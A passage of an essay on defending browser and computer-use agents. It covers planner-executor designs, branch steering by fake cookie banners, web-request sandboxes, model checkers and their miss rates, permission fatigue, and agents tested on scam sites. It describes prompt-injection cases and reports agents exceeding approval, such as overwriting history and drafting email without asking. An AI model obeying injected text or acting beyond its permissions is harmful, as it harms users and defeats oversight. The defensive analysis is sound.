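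Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that screens are predictable enough for a planner to write out the possibilities in advance. In their system, CaMeL-NOVA, the planner writes one program with a branch for each situation it expects might arise. A vision model acts as the reader and can describe the screen, check whether a stated condition holds, and locate a button.

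For instance, an agent following a plan to download a bill from a website might first check whether a browser is open, and open one if not. After loading the site, it checks whether a cookie banner is covering the page. If so, it has the vision model find the banner's button and clicks it. Otherwise it goes straight to looking for the link to the bills. The planner wrote all these steps before the vision model saw anything, so text on the screen can't add a step.

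Such plans are far longer than plans for named tools. The middle row of the table shows CaMeL on screens when the planner isn't given instructions to check the screen before it acts.

| System | Lines of code per plan | Tool calls | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL on AgentDojo | 51.8 | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| CaMeL on screens, without the extra instructions | 71.6 | 19.8 | 11.3 |
| CaMeL-NOVA on screens | 213.3 | 41.1 | 39.7 |

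About half of each plan consists of fallbacks that don't run on a given attempt. On 60 tasks with three attempts each, the system solved 11 without these fallbacks and 35 with them.

Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-NOVA keeps up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. This figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently those that an unprotected Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had solved. CaMeL-NOVA solved 62 of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 31, or 28%, with a single attempt. The higher figure assumes that someone can tell which of the five plans will work. This is easy on a benchmark, where each plan can be tried from a clean copy, but an agent that has submitted the wrong form on a real website can't start again that way. The unprotected agent was also limited to 15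 steps and scored well below its published result.

The planner's quality mattered more than the vision model's. With three quite different vision models, CaMeL-NOVA solved between 65% and 68% of the 60 tasks within five attempts. Later models may therefore close more of the gap, since the most capable model in the system is the planner, which never sees the screen. Writing the whole plan at once also keeps token use fairly low. CaMeL-NOVA used 1.9 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, while a version built on Fides, which calls the planner again at every step, used almost 30 times as many.

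### Branch steering

Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's data policies because a policy can restrict who receives an email but can do little to restrict a click at a point on the screen. CaMeL-NOVA therefore guarantees only the control flow, and an attacker can still influence which of the planned branches runs.

They call this branch steering. Suppose the plan says to close any cookie banner, and an advertisement on the page looks like one. The vision model identifies it as a cookie banner, the program takes the corresponding branch, and the agent clicks on the advertisement, which may open a website the attacker controls. The attacker has falsified the result of a check in the plan without adding any actions to it. Cookie banners are a convenient target because almost every browsing plan handles them, so the attacker doesn't need to know much about the user's task.

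Foerster and colleagues tried two defenses. One compares the vision model's answer with the page's code, and the other asks a different model to confirm the answer. The code comparison exposed the false banner in one common type of advertisement but not in another. The second model struggled to catch false banners without also flagging harmless pages, and these false alarms made the agent less useful. Specially altered images got past both defenses, even when the researchers set them to accept many false alarms for the sake of security.

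The fixed plan still limits the damage. An attacker can't get the agent to email a password if no branch of the plan sends email. To redirect a bank transfer, the attacker would need a plan that includes a transfer, and would probably have to falsify several answers consistently. A user or another program can also inspect the plan before it runs, which isn't possible when an agent chooses each step as it goes.

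A plan can be sound and still rest on false information. In tests of several agents, Peters-Gill and colleagues saw a specialist agent fail to find data for the requested machine or dates and return data for a similar machine or nearby dates instead. The program that requested the data had been written in advance, and it continued as if the data were correct. There was no attacker, and every action was in the plan. An agent that reads results as it works can be fooled by them, but it may also notice that they are about the wrong machine, while a planner that never sees them can catch only the problems it planned to check for.

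## Who decides what a given task permits?

In all of these designs, someone has to choose the rule for what the agent may do. CaMeL's policies stop a misdirected email only if someone has specified who may receive which document. Browsers mostly avoid this problem because the same-origin policy is one rule that applies to every page, whatever the user is doing there. On Android, the rules differ between apps, but a developer chooses them for a program with a fixed purpose.

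An agent gets a new purpose with every request. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The right rule would let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser. Nobody could have written this rule in advance. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the rule has to change, and by then the agent has read text written by strangers. Clearing the context window before changing the rule would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

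A request may also lack the information needed to choose a rule. If a user asks an agent to order whatever Anna's email mentions, the right permissions depend on the email, which is the kind of text that shouldn't determine them.

### The gap between a click and its effect

Suppose the rule is that the agent may spend at most $50 on Amazon. The harness receives only a click at a point on the screen, such as 246 pixels across and 1,023 down. It can't enforce the rule by screen position, because the same point may be a photograph on one page and the order button on the next. People think of rules in terms of purchases and emails, but the software that enforces them receives clicks and keystrokes. Security researchers call this mismatch the semantic gap.

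Some agents narrow the gap by identifying the element they want to click. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) describes an agent that reads the accessibility tree, an outline of the page that browsers prepare for screen readers. The outline lists buttons and text boxes with their roles and labels, and the agent refers to each one by number. A harness can check the label before it allows a click. But many sites leave buttons unlabeled, and a label doesn't guarantee what the button does.

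Blocking a particular tool doesn't work well either. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) considered stopping an agent from opening the discussion site Hacker News directly, but in their experiments the agent could still get there by searching for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicking the result.

### Checking web requests instead of clicks

CELLMATE is a sandbox for browser agents that Meng and colleagues built as a Chrome extension. It checks the requests that the browser sends to websites when the agent clicks. Amazon gets an order only if the browser sends it a particular request, no matter how the agent reaches the order button. Requests also have a more stable meaning than clicks. For example, one kind of request to GitLab always adds a new access key to the user's account.

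CELLMATE needs an agent sitemap, which a website publishes to match each security-relevant request to a named action. The paper's example for Amazon includes ViewCart, UpdateCart and PlaceOrder. Policies then allow these actions, forbid them or allow them under a condition. Meng and colleagues expect each website's developers to write the sitemap and most of the policies. Company administrators could also write policies, as could trusted outside groups like the one that maintains EasyList, a list used by ad blockers.

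Suppose a user asks an agent to view their Amazon cart and check out if the total is no more than $50. CELLMATE would handle the request like this:

1. A language model receives the user's request, with no web content, and names the sites the task needs. Here it names only Amazon.
2. The model receives the request again, with Amazon's list of policies, and selects the smallest set that is enough for the task. It chooses one policy for viewing the cart and another for placing an order up to a maximum amount, which it sets to $50.
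3. The user sees the chosen policies and the amount, and can change them before approving.
4. The agent starts work. The policies stay fixed unless the user changes them.
5. When the browser tries to send an order, ordinary code compares the total with $50 and blocks the order if it is too high.

A hostile product review can't affect which policies the model chooses, because the model doesn't read any web pages when choosing them. The review may still fool the agent, but the agent can't raise the limit.

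Even this simple limit takes some care to enforce. Amazon's order request doesn't contain the total, so CELLMATE has to read it from the checkout page and store it. If the agent changes a quantity and orders immediately, the stored total may be out of date. Meng and colleagues therefore slow the agent down between actions that change something. A fooled agent could also place two orders of $49 each. CELLMATE can prevent this by counting orders, but only if the user or an administrator has set a maximum number.

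### How well CELLMATE works

Meng and colleagues tested policy selection on 209 shopping, travel and software-development tasks, using GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model chose exactly the right policies for more than 94% of the tasks in every category. Choosing values such as the $50 was harder. The models got both the policies and the values right on 81% to 97% of the 32 shopping tasks that needed values.

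Newer models would probably do better, but real requests may also be harder than these tasks, which the researchers had rewritten to include realistic limits and name the site clearly. CELLMATE refuses a request to buy a coffee maker if the user doesn't say where to buy it.

Some errors matter more than others. In one case, a model allowed the agent to create a list on a shopping site but omitted permission to rename it, which the user had also requested. Omissions like this make the task fail. In another case, a model treated a wishlist as a shopping cart and allowed the agent to add items to the cart. An unneeded permission gives an attacker more actions to exploit. But the user writes the request, so the attacker can't try different wordings to cause such an error. An error rate of a few percent is therefore less worrying here than in a filter that reads the attacker's text.

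CELLMATE added a modest delay. A series of 11 page visits on GitLab took 13.93 seconds without it. With it, the series took 7.25% longer for a sitemap of 100 entries and 15% longer for 300. In normal use, the agent would spend much more time waiting for its model.

Meng and colleagues tested CELLMATE's security on the GitLab part of WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections against browser agents. The user's tasks are to comment on an issue and to upvote one, while the attacker has 12 goals, such as stealing an access token or deleting a project. WASP's own attacks are weak. They succeeded less than 17% of the time against OpenAI's o1 and less than 7% against the other models, all of them now old. The researchers therefore assumed that the attacker fully controlled the agent, and wrote a script for each goal that carried out the attack directly. CELLMATE blocked all 12 attacks.

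All 12 attacks needed an action that the policies didn't allow, so this result mainly confirms that the enforcement code works. WASP also has scenarios on Reddit, where most of the attacker's goals involve posting phishing or harassment. Meng and colleagues didn't test these, because posting a comment is a legitimate action and CELLMATE doesn't check the content of comments.

CELLMATE also doesn't track whether hostile text led to a permitted request. It can't interpret WebSockets, continuous connections that many sites use for live updates, and it handles only one user request per session. If a sitemap is incomplete or wrong, the agent may be as exposed as it would be without CELLMATE.

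### Would websites publish agent sitemaps?

Meng and colleagues argue that websites want to protect their users and attract people who browse with agents. They point out that sites already publish security rules for browsers to enforce and robots.txt files that list pages search engines should avoid. They estimate that writing a sitemap takes about as much effort as documenting a site's functions for programmers. They used GitLab's open-source code to write one by hand for 51 of its functions. Developers would also have to update a sitemap when the site changes.

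Some shops have reason to make their sites easier for agents to use. The Decoder reports that Chrome's auto browse makes purchases through the Universal Commerce Protocol, which Google developed with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair and Target. The protocol gives agents a standard way to search for products, buy them and contact customer service.

But those companies can expect more sales from agents that buy things easily. They have less to gain from a $50 limit because it might lose them a sale, although unwanted orders also lead to refunds and disputes. A site that would rather keep agents out has even less reason to help.

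Meng and colleagues themselves doubt that most websites will soon offer agents named tools in place of buttons. They note that most sites took about two decades to adopt encrypted connections. A sitemap is a smaller change because the site keeps working as before, but sites may also be slow to publish sitemaps. Banks, large shops and companies' internal systems seem the most likely to do so, since they have security staff and a lot to lose. Outside volunteers could write sitemaps for some other popular sites, but they might miss a dangerous request without the source code.

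### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

Google's design for Chrome uses models to determine what a task requires, so it doesn't need help from websites. The gating function that controls Agent Origin Sets determines which sites are relevant to a request. The User Alignment Critic then evaluates individual actions on those sites.

Parker explains that the critic runs after the planning model proposes an action. The critic receives a description of the action, without any unfiltered web content, and approves or rejects it according to the user's goal. If it rejects the action, it gives the planning model feedback so that the model can try something else. After repeated failures, the agent can hand control back to the user.

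Suppose a user asks for soup ingredients, and the recipe page contains hidden text with the false claim that the supermarket needs the customer to confirm their home address. The planning model acts on this claim by trying to open the address settings. The critic's input excludes the claim, so it contains little to justify approving the action.

But the critic also can't read true information on a page. If the supermarket really needs an address before it will show what is in stock, the critic might reject a necessary step. An attacker can still influence the critic indirectly by getting the planning model to propose an action that looks reasonable from its description. Parker doesn't specify what the description contains. If it includes text that the agent is about to type, some of the attacker's words could reach the critic.

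### What a model gets wrong as a judge

Google's accounts of Chrome's agent don't give error rates for the critic, but Anthropic has published them for a similar checker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that approves or blocks the coding agent's actions in place of the user. The model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the results of tool calls because they may contain injected text, and the agent's explanations because they could lead the checker to a bad decision.

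For example, a file might contain an instruction to send the project's passwords to an outside address for "validation". The checker doesn't need to read the file to detect that the user never asked for this. But if the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the checker can't determine whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

In Anthropic's tests, the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees' agents. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The 17% is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

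In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), which didn't give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

Anthropic later improved the checker by giving it more facts, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the checker's miss rate on attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. Christodorescu and colleagues similarly recommend using reliable outside information to correct a model's judgement. They cite SkillFence, which uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to correct a voice assistant's mistakes.

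Another of Anthropic's tests is less informative about how much the checker adds, because the attacks rarely succeeded even without it. None of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09% succeeded against the company's latest models with no checker.

When Chrome's browser process checks a renderer's request for cookies, it follows a fixed rule. Engineers can read the code and correct any mistakes they find. If a model does the checking instead, they can measure how often it makes mistakes but can't prove that it will always enforce a rule. However, a model can judge requests that nobody anticipated. For example, it can decide whether opening the address settings is a reasonable part of buying soup, a kind of decision the browser process never had to make.

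CELLMATE combines the two approaches. A model chooses the rules once, before the agent reads anything hostile, and fixed code enforces them afterwards. The user can check the model's choice, and any mistake in it stays the same for the whole session. The critic needs no sitemap, but it judges each action separately, so an attacker gets more chances to find one it gets wrong. Where sitemaps exist, CELLMATE's approach seems safer. Vardanyan goes further, arguing that developers should give up on general-purpose browsing agents and build specialized ones with limits in code.

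### When Chrome asks the user

A designer can also leave a decision to the user. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* lists steps where the agent may need the user's help.

| What the user has to do | Steps |
|---|---|
| Complete the step personally | Finalize a payment, accept terms of service, create an account |
| Review and confirm | Start a task, send a message, change the user's data, submit a form, schedule an event, open a site with highly sensitive financial or health data |
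| Give permission | Sign in with Google's password manager |

Chrome uses a fixed list to recognize some sensitive sites, such as banks. For other steps, such as sending a message, the agent has to recognize what a button will do, so a misleading page might prevent a confirmation prompt from appearing.

Google tells users that watching their tasks is the most important protection, and that they are responsible for the agent's actions, including unexpected purchases. This is a lot to ask of someone who used an agent to avoid doing the task themselves.

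Other products give users different amounts of control. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and a model that made decisions with little explanation. When the researchers set a tool to "Needs approval" in the Claude chatbot, Claude still created an email draft without asking. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no permission settings for its remote browser, so it could open Gmail there without the approval that ChatGPT required elsewhere.

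### How people respond to permission requests

Android's early permission system relied on users to read a list of an app's permissions before installing the app. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) examined whether people did so, using an online survey and a laboratory study. Egelman (2012), one of the researchers, reported that only 17% of the laboratory participants looked at the permissions during installation, and that another 42% did not know permissions existed.

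Agents ask for permission more often than browsers and operating systems do. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. To test whether people notice dangerous requests, Anthropic had a research company give 1,053 paid testers a coding exercise and replace one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while the model in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

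Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people whose own files were at risk. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half. The decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people stop reading prompts because they get so many.

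A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had approved everything automatically. In 31, the permission prompt didn't give users the information they needed. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

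Letting people set rules in advance could reduce the number of prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this approach with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

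One group of participants approved or rejected every action. For a second group, a model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group chose in advance between "allow", "ask" and "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and accessing private data.

| | User decides every action | Model reviews first | User sets rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
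| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The people who set their own rules blocked the fewest unrequested actions. They set 81% of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People who decided every action approved only 40% of the unrequested ones. The reason isn't clear, but setting a rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk.

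Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Every participant with rules who was asked about calling the airport to confirm the flight approved the call, and many real users might welcome it. Participants also had no real money at risk. But Yan's prompts described every action accurately, and an agent under attack might not do so.

Checking an agent's finished work isn't necessarily easier. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced hidden defects. When they missed a defect, they were often very confident in the work because they had run only general checks or misread the evidence.

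Software could also learn from a user's earlier decisions. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) surveyed 205 people about when they would let an agent use their data, and used the results to design a model that predicts such choices. But a model that learns from approvals may learn from ones the user gave out of fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, and recommend distinguishing what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. For example, a user who lets an agent delete files hasn't asked it to delete any particular file.

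Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of its individual permission requests. Users may reject many plans because they dislike the approach, not because they notice a danger. But the higher rate suggests that they read the plans, so asking them to approve a plan at the start may work better than asking them to approve many small actions along the way.

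### When a fooled model writes the question

A user can check an action only if the confirmation describes it correctly. Suppose hidden text gets an agent to try to send a tax return to an attacker, and the agent's model writes the confirmation message. The attacker's text could also get the model to write "Send the tax return to your accountant?" A careful user would approve this, because it describes what they wanted. Under the strong assumption, the attacker chooses both the action and its description, so the confirmation adds no protection.

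Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its checker for a similar reason. People may need this protection even more, because they get tired and often can't judge the action without an explanation. Showing them the exact command would avoid a false summary, but an accurate prompt can still be uninformative, as the "python3 setup.py" example shows.

It is safer for trusted code to write the question the user sees. Chromium's 2008 design did this with its file-selection window, so a compromised renderer couldn't misrepresent which file the user was choosing. For an agent's email, the harness can take the recipient's address and the attachment's name directly from the tool call and show them to the user. CELLMATE's approval window uses descriptions written by policy writers. A model fills in values such as the $50, but does so before the agent has read any web pages.

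Clicks are harder to describe, but Chrome avoids this problem for purchases by having the user take over. 9to5Google (2026) reports that the user has to press the buy button. This lets the user read the price on the shop's own checkout page instead of relying on the agent's summary.

The checkout page still doesn't show why the agent chose that product. If the agent says it was the cheapest of twelve, the user has to trust the agent or repeat the search.

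## What harm remains when every action was permitted?

Browser makers never expected the sandbox to help users judge whether a shop is real before they press the buy button on its checkout page. Barth and colleagues left phishing out of the attacks that Chromium's 2008 design should prevent. In phishing, a user mistakes a dishonest website for an honest one and gives it a password. The attacker doesn't need to take over the renderer, because it only has to display the page and send what the user types.

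Chromium defended against phishing by informing the user. It highlighted the website's domain name in the address bar, showed a full-page warning before known phishing sites, and displayed extra markings for sites with a special identity certificate. Barth and colleagues called many of these features "orthogonal" to the architecture.

This made sense while a person looked at each page and decided whether to believe it. An agent that shops for its user looks at the pages and makes many of the decisions itself, so a problem that the browser's architects could set aside becomes central. A highlighted domain name doesn't help a user who isn't watching. Blocklists still protect agents, but they miss a lot. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist Chrome uses, flagged fewer than one in five phishing websites, with an average delay of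 4.5 days.

### A fake shop with a $149 vacuum cleaner

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a vacuum cleaner for under $200. The agent finds an unfamiliar shop that offers a well-known model for $149, with good reviews and delivery by Friday. The shop is fake and will never deliver the vacuum cleaner. Its pages make false claims but contain no instructions to the agent.

Limits on which sites the agent can use don't stop the purchase. The gating function behind Chrome's Agent Origin Sets decides whether a site is relevant to the task, and a shop that sells vacuum cleaners is relevant to buying one. The agent still can't open the user's email, but the fraudster doesn't need it. David C's rule, which drops the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the page, would block the purchase because the shop's owner has no right to spend the user's money. But an honest shop's owner has no such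 right either, so the rule would block every purchase.

An operating-system sandbox protects the user's files, which this purchase doesn't touch. It can also restrict which servers the agent contacts, but the agent has to contact a shop to buy anything from it.

A fixed plan doesn't help much either. Before seeing any page, CaMeL's planner could write a program that searches for vacuum cleaners, discards those over $200, and orders the best-rated one left. The reader then accurately reports the price and rating on the fake page, and the program selects that offer. The fraudster hasn't added an action or used branch steering to make the program take the wrong branch. A policy could allow payments only to shops the user already trusts, but then the agent couldn't buy from a new one.

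The $149 price is within the $200 spending limit. The low price may also be why the agent chose this shop, since a fraudster who won't deliver anything can undercut every honest seller.

Finally, trusted code can ask the user to confirm the order, showing the true web address, product and price, all of which match the request. The user might notice that the address is unfamiliar, and this is probably the best remaining chance to stop the purchase. But it depends on the user's ability to spot a fake shop without having seen the pages that might have made them suspicious, because the agent read those pages for them.

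### Card numbers and payment disputes

If the agent types in the user's ordinary card number, the fraudster can try to use it again elsewhere. A single-use card number works for only one payment, so the fraudster can take at most $149 and can't add later charges. One scam that Wu and colleagues studied sold an online course for a one-time price, but its terms enrolled every buyer in a $29-a-month membership.

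Payment companies have begun to offer similar protection for agents. Mastercard issues Agentic Tokens, substitute card credentials that tie an agent to an individual user. Chargeflow's *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026) describes ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November for some US subscribers. Neither the agent nor the shop receives the real card number. The user approves each purchase with a biometric check, such as Face ID, and must approve it again if the shop, items, amount or delivery details change. These limits do not depend on the model's assessment of the shop.

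When the vacuum cleaner doesn't arrive, the user can dispute the payment. According to Chargeflow, a company that helps merchants fight such disputes, the user's bank funds any refund at first. The cost then usually passes to the merchant, or to the merchant's payment processor if the merchant can't pay. If a fake shop disappears, its processor is therefore left with the loss, which gives processors a reason to check the merchants they serve.

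*Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026) reports that Visa released a new framework for agent payments in April 2026. Its October rules make cardholders responsible for whatever a registered agent provider does, as if they had made the payment themselves. This probably matters less for the vacuum cleaner purchase than it seems to, because Visa's ordinary dispute process still applies. The user will find it harder to claim that the payment was unauthorized, but can still complain about the goods as any other buyer could.

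The law is less settled. US rules limit a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use, meaning use by someone without actual, implied or apparent authority. A person who tells an agent to shop has arguably given it such authority, but regulators haven't decided whether it has. In Britain, the Treasury's consultation on agent payments closed in October, and Chargeflow found no published response by mid-November.

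American Express has announced a separate protection for mistaken purchases by registered agents, Fortune (2026) reported in April. According to American Express' *The next generation of commerce*, the protection will cover purchases that deviate from the intent the customer approved. The purchase from the fake offer doesn't deviate, because the user asked for a vacuum cleaner under $200 and the agent ordered one, so the user would have to rely on an ordinary dispute.

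None of this helps if the agent's payment can't be reversed. Chargeflow notes that stablecoins, digital currencies that track the value of ordinary money, have no chargeback process by default.

### Tests with fake shops and misleading pages

*Scamlexity*, by the security company Guardio, describes a real version of the vacuum cleaner case. In 2025 Guardio made a fake Walmart shop with one request to an AI website builder, opened the shop in Perplexity's Comet browser, and told the browser's agent to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, the agent found the watch, filled in the saved address and card details, and completed the order without asking. In others, it refused or left the checkout to the user. Guardio doesn't report how many runs ended each way, so the test shows only that the failure could happen.

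Guardio also sent the agent an email that appeared to come from an investment manager at Wells Fargo, a US bank. The email came from a new address at an unrelated email service and linked to a real phishing page that had been active for days. Comet marked the email as a task from the bank, opened the link, and helped the user fill in the login form. This suggests that leaving the last step to a person may be less protective than it sounds, since the user never saw the sender's address and saw the fake page only after Comet had treated it as genuine.

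*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested agents on dark patterns, which are designs that steer people into choices they didn't intend. For example, a florist's page might add a vase to an order unless the buyer removes it. The study used 600 tasks built for the purpose and 100 copied from real websites. On the built tasks, the patterns worked on agents 60% to 79% of the time, depending on the agent, compared with 31% for people. On the same tasks without the patterns, no agent made the unwanted choice.

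The largest difference was in patterns that suggest other people approve, such as dubious testimonials, which worked on people 18% of the time and on GPT-5 89% of the time. Cuvin and colleagues also found that larger models and models that reasoned longer were more susceptible. The models date from 2025, so the rates are probably out of date, but the result is a reason not to assume that more capable models will avoid such tricks.

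Shi, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, changed the cart or the checkout page while an agent was shopping. One condition added a donation to the cart, and another inflated the total by 20%. That increase would raise the price of the vacuum cleaner to $178.80, still within the user's limit.

Shi and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. With only a general warning that websites might be untrustworthy, every agent that reached the altered page went ahead. When given explicit rules to check the cart and recalculate the total, agents still accepted the extra item in 11% to 27% of cases and the inflated total in 75% to 100%. GPT-5.1 never caught the 20% increase, though it did better when the total was 50% or 100% too high.

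An agent's harness could catch some of these tricks without relying on the model. Ordinary code can add up prices and compare the cart with a list of the user's requests. But it can't determine from the checkout page whether the shop owns any vacuum cleaners.

### Newer models on rebuilt scam sites

The newest of these tests, from November 2026, deals with that harder problem. Wu and colleagues collected websites that victims, watchdogs and authorities had reported as scams, and rebuilt 363 of them to run safely on their own computers. The sites cover 26 languages and include fake shops, investment schemes and rental listings. Each site shows a sign of the fraud before the agent can pay or hand over data. The researchers had to add this sign to about half the sites, because the original fraud would have become apparent only after payment.

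An agent counted as deceived if it took the harmful final step, even if it also warned the user. The table also gives results for shops and services that never deliver, the category closest to the vacuum cleaner case. In a separate test, the researchers asked the agents directly whether each site was a scam.

| Model | Deceived, all scams | Deceived, non-delivery scams | Recognized the scam when asked |
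|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 16% | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 24% | 88% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 27% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 33% | 99% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 49% | 98% |

Most of these are their makers' smaller, cheaper models, so the strongest agents may do better. About half the sites deceived none of the models, and 13 deceived all six. The hardest sites to detect looked like ordinary shops or services and asked for an ordinary payment. A fake shop with no sign of fraud would presumably be harder still.

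The agents often noticed a risk and acted anyway. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had already measured whether agents recognized a trick separately from whether they avoided it, and Wu and colleagues found a large gap between the two. In 45% of the runs where an agent was deceived, it had mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One agent questioned giving a private owner a $150 deposit that wouldn't count toward the rent, then paid it. On an investment site that promised a return of 8,000%, five of the six models invested the user's $200.

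When deceived agents explained why they had continued despite a concern, they usually cited the user's request. Some treated the spending limit as permission to pay unexpected fees. Others read the same kind of request as a reason to stop, because the user hadn't agreed to the site's terms. The agents' explanations may not be the real causes. Wu and colleagues found no clear link between a stated budget and continuing despite a concern.

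The researchers added one sentence to the request, warning that some websites may be scams and telling the agent to check before paying or sharing details. Across the three models tested this way, the deception rate fell by 24 percentage points, from about 25%. The agents completed 3% fewer tasks on legitimate sites. Telling them that their payments were real and irreversible had almost no effect.

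This is encouraging, but the sites were copies of scams written for human victims, and nobody revised them to get past a warned agent. Guardio later observed that an AI browser's network traffic revealed how the agent decided what was safe to click, and warned that fraudsters could use this information to refine a scam page automatically.

### The argument from delegated authority

Suppose an honest shop and a fake one offer the same vacuum cleaner at the same price. The agent sends both shops the same kinds of requests, with the same personal details and payment. Only the honest shop will deliver, but nothing in the requests shows which shop that is. A structural control that checks only the site's relevance, the action, the flow of data and the amount must therefore allow both purchases or block both.

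Containment isn't enough to prevent fraud if the user wants the agent to buy from unfamiliar shops. The fraud abuses the same authority the user delegated to the agent, and taking that authority away would end the task. The model, a second source or a person therefore has to check whether the shop's claims are true.

Ordinary code can enforce a list of approved shops, but somebody still has to judge beforehand which shops belong on it. A security certificate can't replace that judgment, because it only proves who controls a web address, and Barth and colleagues assumed that any attacker could buy an address with a valid certificate.

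The cheapest check is for a developer to have the model itself answer "Is this shop a scam?" before every payment. Prompted this way, the six models identified 97% of the scam sites, including 95% of those that had deceived them. They also wrongly flagged legitimate sites, at rates from 0% to 9% depending on the model and about 4% on average.

Even a small rate of false alarms matters, because most shops are honest. Suppose agents want to use 10,000 shops, and one in 100 is fake. A check with these average rates would flag 97 of the 100 fakes and 396 honest shops. About four in five warnings would be wrong, which would be likely to cause approval fatigue. Two of the six models raised no false alarms, but the test included only 53 legitimate sites, so their true rates could still be several percent.

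A second source can help if the fraudster doesn't control it. Wu and colleagues describe a fake shop that used the name of the supermarket ALDI and bought the top sponsored result in a Google search for a television on wheels. Google's AI summary on the same results page correctly stated that ALDI didn't sell one. But agents may not look for such evidence. When the researchers explicitly allowed two of the models to consult other websites, neither did in 100 runs. A developer could instead have the harness look up every new shop before payment, though a fraudster can also plant reviews on other sites.

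People are not reliable judges either. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that scams cost victims $442 billion in one year. They didn't test people on their rebuilt sites, so an agent that falls for 11% of those sites might be more careful than its user. The argument from delegated authority is only that someone or something has to make the judgment, and that a sandbox can't. It doesn't favor people over models.

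### Can limits on losses make up for undetected lies?

Institutions also give authority to people who will sometimes believe a lie. In OpenAI's comparison, an employer caps the refunds a customer-service worker can give. By this reasoning, an agent doesn't have to recognize every fake shop if the user can get the money back.

This is a good reply in the case of the vacuum cleaner. A single-use card number caps the loss at $149, the user will notice when no parcel comes, and a bank can reverse the payment. An agent that sometimes fell for a fake shop could still be worth using.

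The comparison between agents and employees is weaker when it comes to who pays, because an employer bears the cost of its staff's mistakes. According to Chargeflow, no rule makes the company behind an agent liable for a disputed purchase. Under the terms of ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI doesn't fund refunds unless the law requires it. The company best placed to improve an agent's judgment may therefore lose little when the agent makes a mistake.

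The reply also works less well when the agent makes a bad choice from an honest seller. A TinyFish newsletter repeats an example from lawyers at Goodwin. An agent books a flight on the right route, within budget and from an approved seller, but with a one-hour connection in which the traveler has to clear customs and re-check their bags. The ticket is useless, yet the agent followed every instruction and the seller did nothing wrong. American Express warns that its protection may not cover requests for something subjective, such as the "best" product.

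Many bad choices are harder to notice than a missed connection. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which agents bought meals and home repairs from agents representing businesses. Some businesses falsely claimed awards, invented thousands of satisfied customers, or warned of food poisoning at their competitors. GPT-4o and two small open models often paid these businesses more as a result. The tactics had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

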